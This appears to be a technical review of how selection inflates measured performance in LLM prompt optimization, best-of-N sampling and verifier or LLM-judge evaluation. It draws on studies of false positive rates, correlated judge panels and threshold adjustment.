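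Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used shrinkage when tuning the prompt of a mental-health chatbot. Over eight rounds, they tested new prompts on real users and usually adopted the one with the best next-day return rate. Multiplying the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%, which shrinkage reduced to 13.2%. The app's overall return rate rose by 13.7% over the same period. The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways too.

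The difficulty is estimating A and B. Hu and Tang estimated them from the system's own records of which items each new instruction got right. With 16 items, the real advantage of a round's highest-scoring instruction over the round's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Shrinking the measured advantages brought their mean within 0.6 points of the real mean, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. Over whole runs, shrinkage removed most of the average bias but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. It corrected too much on TREC, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K.

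The error variance B is harder to estimate for a reward model or LLM judge because much of the scorer's error repeats. Suppose B is 1, but only 0.2 of it comes from error that changes when the scorer grades the same completion again. A developer who estimates B from repeated scores gets 0.2 and attributes the remaining 1.8 of the total variance of 2 to quality. The correction reduces the winning score at N = 16 from 2.50 to only 2.25, although the completion's true quality is 1.25. The developer needs labels that don't come from the scorer to measure the rest of the error.

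### Scoring the winner on fresh data

The other correction is to retest the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. Luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the new result is right on average. Hu and Tang compared this with shrinkage in 151 runs that used 16 selection items. They estimated the gain over the original instruction, which averaged 6.2 points. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error.

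| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Testing the original and final instructions on 64 fresh items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 planned for the search. This removes the bias, but the typical error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average gain. The estimate also stays unbiased only if the developer doesn't use the fresh items to choose again. Testing ten finalists on the same 64 items and picking the best would bias the winner's score upward again.

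If questions are scarce, a developer can divide them into two parts, choose on one and evaluate on the other. Zhang and colleagues repeat this with ten random divisions and average the results, so the final result depends less on any one division.

Testing on new questions removes luck in the sample but not systematic scorer error. If best-of-16 runs on new questions and the same reward model grades the winners, each winner is still the highest-scoring of 16 completions, so the average score is again too high. The developer then needs independent labels, such as reference answers, expert judgments or a much more thorough set of tests, but only for the submitted completions. In the running example, labelling 100 of the completions that rejection sampling submits would give an accuracy of about 66%, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

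Scoring the selected completion with a second model may not remove the overstatement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that use a predictive model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefits. It simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no policy could raise employment above the level from random assignment, and the usual methods still reported gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that large false gains can remain when one model is used to choose the policy and another, trained on separate data, is used to evaluate it. Both models can have the same systematic errors, so both can overrate the chosen policy.

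### Stricter acceptance rules

Greedy acceptance can keep changes that were merely lucky, so requiring stronger evidence seems an obvious fix. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tried this with small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 selection questions. The test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and counting only questions where exactly one of the two prompts is right. The stake grows by half when the new prompt is right and falls by half when the old one is. The system adopts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the new prompt is no better and the questions are fresh.

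When there was no large improvement to find, greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no real gain. The stricter rule accepted almost none. When Shawn planted one helpful change among the proposals, the stricter rule accepted only that change. With the 1.5B model, though, greedy acceptance was just as accurate in the end.

Hu and Tang found no overall benefit from the acceptance rules they tested over whole runs. With 16 selection items, a rule calibrated on earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% interval: 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Another rule, which chose the best candidate on half of the items and required it to win on the other half too, ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be chance. A standard significance test at the 5% level lowered performance on TREC by 7.4 points with the 1.5B model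 and 12.3 with the 7B model, because it rejected so many real improvements.

On single decisions with fresh items, the calibrated rule had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the selection set may already make greedy acceptance stricter, though they didn't isolate this mechanism. If an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% scores 75% on the selection set by luck, a new instruction has to beat 75% on the same items.

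An inflated estimate can also lead to a good choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the winner's curse from regret, the true value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose two strategies have true accuracies of 60% and 63%, but the first is chosen because it has the higher measured accuracy, 68%. Its estimate is 8 points too high, but the regret is only 3 points. In the paper's simulations of randomized experiments, choosing the option with the highest estimate gave the lowest regret. Choosing on one part of the data and evaluating on the other gave better estimates of the winner's true value, unless the options differed greatly.

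## When does scoring error reverse the order of two strategies?

A developer choosing between two strategies only needs to know which is better, so overestimating both by the same amount does no harm. But scoring errors that favor the worse strategy can make it score higher than the better one. The simplest case to analyze is one where a separate verifier grades the answers each strategy submits but plays no part in choosing them.

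### Grading with a separate verifier

If a strategy's true accuracy is A, the share of its answers that the verifier passes is

pass rate = TPR × A + FPR × (1 − A).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange this as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × A, which is a straight line in A. With the running example's TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.2, it gives:

| True accuracy | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
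|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

A strategy's pass rate is higher than its accuracy when the verifier passes more wrong answers than it fails correct ones. This happens with weak strategies because they submit many wrong answers. Nearly all of a strong strategy's answers are correct, so the verifier's errors mostly lower its pass rate. The two kinds of error cancel at an accuracy of FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 0.67 here.

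If the same error rates apply to every strategy and TPR is higher than FPR, the more accurate strategy has the higher expected pass rate. The gap between two strategies is multiplied by TPR − FPR, so in this example a true lead of 10 points looks like a lead of 7. Detecting the smaller lead takes about twice as many graded questions, but with enough of them the measured order will be correct.

Even when scoring error preserves the order of two strategies, it can lead a developer to choose the wrong one if the more accurate strategy costs more. Suppose its extra computing costs as much as 8 points of accuracy are worth. Its true lead of 10 points justifies that cost, but scoring error shrinks the measured lead to 7 points. A developer who trusts the measured pass rates will stay with the cheaper strategy and miss a net gain worth 2 points of accuracy.

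### Error rates that differ between strategies

Unequal error rates can reverse the order even when cost plays no role. Suppose the TPR is 0.9 for two strategies, but the second one's mistakes are harder to spot:

| | True accuracy | FPR | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 |
| Second strategy | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.495 + 0.18 = 0.675 |

The second strategy is 5 points worse but appears nearly 10 points better. With everything else fixed, any FPR above 0.19 for the second strategy reverses the order, so 0.4 is more than enough. Grading more questions doesn't fix this and only makes the wrong order look more certain.

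A developer who knows the error rates can undo the distortion by solving the pass-rate formula for accuracy:

A = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Lee and colleagues recommend this 1978 correction, with error rates estimated from human labels. If each strategy gets its own error rates, the formula gives 0.60 for the first and 0.55 for the second. If the developer measures error rates only on the first strategy and uses them for both, the second strategy's estimate becomes 0.72, and its false lead grows from nearly 10 points to 12.

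*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, and two larger models judged their answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw pass rates put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For one judge, TPR − FPR was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

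Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, although it was actually ahead. Correcting with separate error rates for each model no longer ranked Gemma behind with confidence, but it left intervals about 100 points wide because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, which was close to zero for Gemma. PPI++ starts from the accuracy on the labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine that estimate. It put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true lead.

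Small differences in error rates can reverse the order of two strategies that are nearly tied. On the mathematics questions, Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges graded the two models. The raw pass rates still put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, again with intervals that excluded a tie.

A change of judge can also change the order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran five LLM judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for one. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and the judges' rank correlations with the voters translate into these counts:

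| Judge | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 |

Coin flips would get 18 on average. Part of the disagreement was systematic. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite rated systems from their own makers more highly than the voters did, and Luna strongly favored Anthropic's systems. Collecting more verdicts didn't fix this. Of the pairs that Han and Kim tested, 23 had a fairly clear voter preference, and in 16 of those Luna's verdicts did not reliably reproduce that preference at any sample size up to 100. But the votes record what users liked, so a judge that disagrees with the voters may sometimes judge correctness better than they do.

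Selection can also make error rates unequal. Suppose a weak generator uses rejection sampling with the running example's verifier and reaches an accuracy of 0.66. The alternative is a single sample from a stronger generator, with an accuracy of 0.75. A second verifier with the same average error rates grades both. The single sample's pass rate is 0.725. Every wrong answer from the weak generator has already passed one verifier, however, so it may be unusually likely to pass another. The order reverses if the second verifier passes more than 39% of these wrong answers, rather than the average 20%. At 60%, for example, the weak generator's pass rate is 0.80.

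### When the same verifier selects and grades

The extreme case is a verifier that grades its own selections. It passes every answer it selected, right or wrong, so its TPR and FPR on submitted answers are both 1. The pass rate then measures only how often the verifier found an answer to accept, and gives no information about how accurate those answers are.

In the running example, the verifier accepts at least one of N completions with probability 1 − 0.59^N, and the success formula from earlier gives the true success rate:

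| Completions drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.41 | 0.88 | nearly 1.00 |
| True success | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Overstatement | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The order of the three columns is still right. With one generator, one verifier and questions of equal difficulty, true success is always the pass rate times the verifier's precision, 0.66. The order can be wrong when the verifier's precision differs between strategies.

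With the three-grade scorer from the same example and 16 completions, a lenient threshold, which accepts high and medium grades, has a pass rate of nearly 1.00 and a true success rate of 0.66. A strict threshold, which accepts only high grades, has a pass rate of 0.96 and a true success rate of 0.78. Ranking by pass rate therefore favors the lenient threshold by about 4 points, even though the strict threshold's true success rate is 12 points higher. Making a verifier more lenient never lowers its own pass rate, and a verifier that accepts everything has a pass rate of 1.00.

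The comparison with the stronger generator also becomes less accurate. If the running example's verifier grades everything, 16 completions from the weak generator get a pass rate of nearly 1.00, while the stronger generator's single sample again gets 0.725. The weak generator therefore appears 27 points better, although it is actually 9 points worse.

Search engine researchers have measured this effect. A search system returns a ranked list of documents, and an LLM judge can either reorder the list or grade it. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examined 75 entries to a 2024 evaluation of search systems, using document grades from both human assessors and an LLM judge called UMBRELA. Among the top 60 systems, roughly 8% of pairs were ordered differently under the human grades than under the LLM grades. Clarke and Dietz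 then simulated every system reordering its results by UMBRELA's grades.

The reordering improved the lists according to the human grades, so the judge was useful for selection, but it failed at grading the reordered lists. It gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while the human grades put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Disagreement between the judge and the human grades about the order of pairs rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five systems the rank correlation was −0.40, so 7 of the 10 pairs were in the opposite order. The human grades covered only 27 queries, which leaves the order of such similar systems uncertain, but the judge's scores were inflated by far too much for chance to explain.

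One team had entered a system designed to exploit the judge. The system pooled documents from 15 searches and ranked them using LLM judgments. It placed 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human ones. A developer can unintentionally cause the same kind of discrepancy by building a good judge into a system and later testing the system with a similar judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) therefore advises against grading a system with any procedure it may contain, or a similar one.

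### When extra samples have a price

Numerical scores create a similar problem. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, going from best-of-4 to best-of-16 raises the winner's average score from 1.46 to 2.50 and its average quality from 0.73 to 1.25. Best-of-16 ranks first on both measures, so the inflated scores still lead to the right choice if we ignore the compute used for sampling.

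Now suppose the 12 extra completions cost something. By the scores they are worth 1.04, but they are really worth 0.52. Below a price of 0.52, best-of-16 is the better strategy by either measure, and above 1.04, best-of-4 is. At any price in between, the scores favor best-of-16 and the developer would be better off with best-of-4. That range runs from about 0.043 to 0.087 per completion. At 0.05, for example:

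| | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Score minus cost | 1.26 | 1.70 |
| Quality minus cost | 0.53 | 0.45 |

A scorer that grades its own selections exaggerates the benefit of searching more, so the developer searches too much, whereas a separate verifier with equal error rates shrinks the measured difference between strategies, so the developer searches too little.

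### Only the difference between the errors matters

Iyengar gives a simple bound on how much value a developer can lose this way. For each strategy c, let S(c) be its true value and e(c) the error in its estimate, so that the estimate is S(c) + e(c). Let c* be the best strategy and ĉ the one with the highest estimate, which the developer chooses. Since ĉ has the highest estimate,

S(ĉ) + e(ĉ) ≥ S(c*) + e(c*).

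Moving the terms around gives

regret = S(c*) − S(ĉ) ≤ e(ĉ) − e(c*).

An error that all strategies share appears in both terms on the right and cancels. If every estimate is 30 points too high, regret is zero. The same bound holds after subtracting costs, provided that the developer knows the costs exactly. Here it is for three of the examples above:

| Choice | Error for the chosen strategy | Error for the best strategy | Upper limit on regret | Actual regret |
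|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second strategy (FPR 0.4) over first (FPR 0.1) | +0.125 | −0.02 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| 16 weak completions over one strong one, same verifier | +0.34 | −0.025 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-16 over best-of-4, extra cost of 1.00 | +1.25 | +0.73 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the last row, regret approaches the limit of 0.52 as the price rises towards 1.04, so no tighter bound can hold in general. The first two rows are more typical, because much of the error only offsets the true gap between the strategies.

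Iyengar also proves that the developer is certain to pick the best strategy if that strategy's true lead over the runner-up is larger than the spread of the errors (the highest error minus the lowest). This guarantee rarely applies when the leading strategies perform about equally well, but then picking the wrong one lowers performance only slightly.

Much of the error in the estimates can cancel when two strategies are compared. When Iyengar's planning method chose strategies for CodeContests problems, using the public tests as the verifier, the worst estimate was off by 6.0 points on average. The errors for the chosen and best strategies differed by only 1.5 points, and the regret was 0.6. Most of the error arose because the test problems happened to be easier or harder than the pilot problems, which shifted the errors for all strategies in the same direction.

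Verifier errors cancel less completely when the strategies use different generators or rely on the verifier to different degrees. The best-known example is choosing between many samples from a weak model and one sample from a strong model.

### Can a weak model catch up by sampling more?

Stroebl and colleagues studied this choice in 2024. They selected HumanEval and MBPP programs with each benchmark's original tests, then graded them with a much larger suite. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from early open ones such as CodeGen and Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, the strongest in the study.

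For each model, they looked at the programs that passed the original tests and calculated what share also passed the larger suite. That share is the precision of the original tests, and so the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited samples. A weak model can therefore never catch up if

accuracy of the weak model's passing programs < single-sample accuracy of the strong model.

For many of the weaker models, no number of samples could match a single GPT-4o program. If the original tests had also been used to grade the programs, a weak model with enough samples would have appeared to beat GPT-4o.

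For example, one of the wrong programs, written by CodeGen-6B, was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It did that, but it also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 would come back as 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Across model families, the share of passing programs that were correct rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy. Weak tests on particular tasks caused most of this relationship. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis and on 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks. The relationship was stronger when the analysis was limited to those tasks.

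The exact figures are uncertain partly because the weakest models never produced a passing program for some tasks, so the accuracy of their passing programs on those tasks is unknown. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, produced no passing program for a substantial share of HumanEval tasks, even after 1,000 samples per task. Stroebl and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits by assuming that any passing programs for such tasks would be all correct or all incorrect.

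The larger test suites also contain errors. The researchers removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, because the suite was probably wrong. That rule keeps tasks where the suite wrongly rejects only some programs. They also mention tasks with unclear instructions, such as one where programs failed for raising an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list. As noted earlier, a separate inspection of MBPP found that only about half of the programs caught by the extended tests were wrong. The HumanEval results are therefore more reliable than the MBPP results.

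### When a wrong answer does harm

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program, because someone may use it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a reward of 1 and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If no program passed within K attempts, the reward was 0. They ignored the cost of computing, calculated the average reward for every K up to 200, and repeated this with 1,000 random orderings of the samples.

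More attempts never hurt when there was no penalty, but with a penalty the best number of attempts, K, was often below 10. At a penalty of 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. At high enough penalties it was zero, meaning the model was too risky to use at all.

More attempts can reduce the reward because, as noted earlier, a program accepted after several rejections is more likely to belong to a hard task and to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program at each attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. From these numbers one can work out what each attempt adds, as a share of all tasks:

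| Attempt | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Correct per wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

An attempt is worth making as long as the number in the last column is higher than the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the system should stop after two attempts. With a penalty of 4, it should stop after one, because allowing a second turns an average reward of 0.12 into a loss of 0.04. With a penalty above 5.1, it shouldn't make any attempts. The last column never drops below about 0.6, so with a penalty smaller than that, the system should keep going indefinitely.

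The pass rate rises from 67% after one attempt to 82% after two and keeps rising with further attempts, so ranking the strategies by pass rate reverses their correct order when the penalty is 4.

The best K was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially at low penalties, because their share of wrong programs grew much more slowly with K. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also didn't estimate the penalty in any real use, and it might be small for someone who reviews every program before running it.

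The programs that wrongly passed also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did when the prompt asked for a particular naming style, a comment on every line or a limit on line length. The extra attempts therefore have a further drawback, which the tests can't detect.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

These results are from 2024 and concern models that are now old. In 2026 Iyengar rechecked the link between model strength and false positives, and the result seems at first to contradict the original. Stroebl and colleagues say that weaker models have more false positives, but Iyengar's HumanEval rates, mentioned earlier, rise with strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

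They are measuring different things. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use the term for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Iyengar uses it as this reference does, for the share of wrong programs that pass. Both statements can be true at once. Suppose each of two generators writes 1,000 programs and the tests pass every correct one:

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
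|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 18 | 30 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 15% (18 of 118) | 3% (30 of 930) |

The tests are 15 times as likely to miss a bug from the strong generator as one from the weak generator. But the weak generator produces far more bugs for each correct program, so its passing programs are about five times as likely to be wrong. Its accuracy with unlimited samples is 85%, below the 90% that the strong generator gets with one. For the weak generator to exceed 90%, the tests' FPR on its programs would have to be below about 1.2%.

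Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.97 between single-sample accuracy and false positive rate across 17 models on HumanEval, and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. These figures come from programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so they confirm the pattern in that data but don't show whether it holds for newer models. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs for the CodeContests benchmark and found the same ordering, though with only three generators.

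LLM judges show the pattern as well. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. For a fair comparison, they used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. Weak models tended to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make an early error and reason consistently from it.

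Filtering with a verifier helps weak generators more, because it removes more of their mistakes. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This was one of the most favorable cases. Over whole sets of problems, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong model.

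The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Zhou and colleagues gave both generators the same verifier, while Stroebl and colleagues compared a weak model with a verifier to a strong model without one. In both cases the weak model narrows the gap, and whether it overtakes the strong one depends on the specific numbers. A developer who applies an FPR measured on the weak generator to the strong one will underestimate how many of the strong generator's mistakes the verifier accepts, and so will expect too much from adding a verifier to it.

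### Adjusting the threshold for each generator

For reward models, simply setting a separate threshold for each generator fixes part of this problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500. With the same threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar instead set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9, about as many as expected by chance.

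The reward models generally gave higher scores to the larger model's answers, both right and wrong. Raising the threshold by the same amount cancels this shift. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust because a program either passes or fails, and neither do judges that return only "correct" or "incorrect".

A shared threshold can even change which generator gives better results. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers from a weak generator average 0 and its correct answers average 2. A stronger generator's answers score 0.5 higher in both groups. The weak generator is right 50% of the time and the strong one 60%. Rejection sampling then gives:

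| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator, threshold 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Strong generator, threshold 1 | 93% | 31% | 82% |
| Strong generator, threshold 1.5 | 84% | 16% | 89% |

With the shared threshold, the weak generator is the better choice, even when both are evaluated with perfect labels. With its own threshold, the strong generator wins by 5 points. A developer who reuses the old threshold can therefore reject the better generator only because the threshold doesn't suit it. Best-of-N avoids this problem when all N completions come from one generator, since adding 0.5 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If the batch mixes completions from both generators, the shift matters because it raises the scores of the strong generator's wrong answers relative to the weak generator's correct ones.

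Iyengar's test covers two generators from one family on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that the remedy works for every change of generator. Setting the new threshold also requires labels showing which of the new generator's answers are correct.

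## Do repeated checks, several scorers or other selection rules reduce selection errors?

A developer who can't get a better scorer can still check each completion several times, combine several scorers, or use a selection rule that depends less on the top score. Each method can raise accuracy by several points, but can also lower it. Extra checks help little when the judges make the same mistakes, and most alternative selection rules fail on questions where the correct answer is rare.

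### Asking a judge again

If separate checks make independent errors, a majority vote among them improves quickly. Suppose each call to the running example's verifier errs independently of the others:

| Calls per completion | TPR | FPR | Precision at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

By the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

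In practice, LLM judges tend to repeat their own mistakes and share one another's. Iyengar models this by giving each completion its own acceptance rate, the probability that a single call accepts it. A majority vote over many calls then accepts completions with rates above one half and rejects those with rates below it. A wrong answer that passes 75% of single calls will therefore almost always pass the vote.

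Write T_k and F_k for the TPR and FPR of a majority of k calls. Precision depends on the ratio of the two, so k calls lower the precision ceiling, compared with one call, exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Voting lowers the ceiling if it raises the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers pass 75% of calls and the rest pass 5%, so the FPR is 0.47 for one call and 0.60 for a vote over many calls. If 90% of correct answers always pass and 10% never do, the TPR stays at 0.90, and with p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 0.56 to 0.50. But if every correct answer passes 60% of calls, voting raises the TPR from 0.60 to 1, and the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53 despite the higher FPR.

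Iyengar tested the condition on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers, using verdicts from eight LLM judges. Each call went to one of the eight at random. The results differed between the two benchmarks:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls relative to one | 5% higher | 25% lower |
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine calls relative to one | 3% higher | 7% higher |
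| Questions on which nine calls raised the precision ceiling | under 40% | 86% |
| Change in accuracy at N = 4 to 64 | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a majority vote of eight judges raised acceptance of wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 and of correct answers from 0.931 to 0.955. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges, so the majority vote accepted them too. Requiring six acceptances would still let that third through and would reject more correct answers. On GPQA, judges who accepted a wrong answer were outvoted more often, and voting gained 1.2 points with four completions, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grew with the number of completions because precision matters more once the system is almost sure to find an answer it accepts.

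Predicting the GPQA gains from the judges' pooled error rates would have given 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, two to three times the actual gains. Predictions calculated question by question from a labelled pilot's completions and verdicts were within 0.2 points. Nine calls also cost nine times as much as one, so choosing a whole strategy involves weighing the extra calls against the additional completions that money could buy.

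### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Using different models as judges ought to make their errors more independent. A formula from survey statistics shows how far it does. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is about as variable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As k grows this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited panel is worth only 2.5 independent judges.

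Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four datasets. Three of the datasets ask how two short texts relate and have labels from 100 people per item. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if judges with the same individual error rates voted independently.

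| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the panel did worse than its best judge. A developer needs labeled data to identify that judge, so one without labels might still prefer the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

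Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Models from different developers didn't make especially different mistakes, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

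Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels on 400 response pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related comparisons. Their frontier panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed panel adds three Gemini models and the five small open models.

| Panel | Worth in independent judges (RewardBench) | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
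|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three frontier models | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, the highest of any panel, but were still by far the best three to use there. The effective number of judges measures how much voting can add to the judges' individual accuracy, but doesn't measure that accuracy itself. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best. The three frontier models' vote was right 68.0% of the time, below their individual average of 71%.

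Shared errors also distort comparisons between strategies. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, and a significance test that treats these as 1,000 independent observations will understate the uncertainty. In 28% of simulated comparisons on one part of RewardBench, the difference was significant under such a test but not under one that counted each pair once.

Neither study used its panels to pick among many completions from one generator. Iyengar's MATH-500 results suggest that the problem carries over.

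### Weighting many weak scorers

A plain vote or average gives a poor scorer as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* used 33 reward models and LLM judges whose individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. With plentiful labels, a weighted combination beat a simple average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the questions, fitting the weights directly to those labels lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average.

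The paper's own method, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from how often the scorers agree. It first converts every score to an accept or reject vote and discards the least reliable scorers. The 1% of labels serve mainly to estimate p, the share of completions that are correct. Weaver then assumes that, once you know whether a completion is correct, one scorer's vote tells you nothing more about another's. Under this assumption, two scorers' votes can be correlated only because both respond to correctness. Writing d for a scorer's TPR minus its FPR, the covariance between the votes of scorers 1 and 2 is

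c₁₂ = p(1 − p) · d₁ · d₂.

Three scorers give three such equations, which can be solved for each d:

d₁ = √( c₁₂ · c₁₃ / (c₂₃ · p(1 − p)) ).

Suppose the first scorer is the verifier from the running example, with d = 0.7, and the other two have d = 0.5 and 0.2. At p = 0.3 the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.0735, c₁₃ = 0.0294 and c₂₃ = 0.021, and the formula gives d = 0.7 for the first scorer. That scorer accepts 41% of completions, so we can calculate, without labelling its votes, that its TPR is 0.41 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.90 and its FPR is 0.41 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.20. Weaver fits equations of this kind for all the scorers together, then combines their votes with Bayes' rule, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that a completion is correct by that scorer's TPR/FPR.

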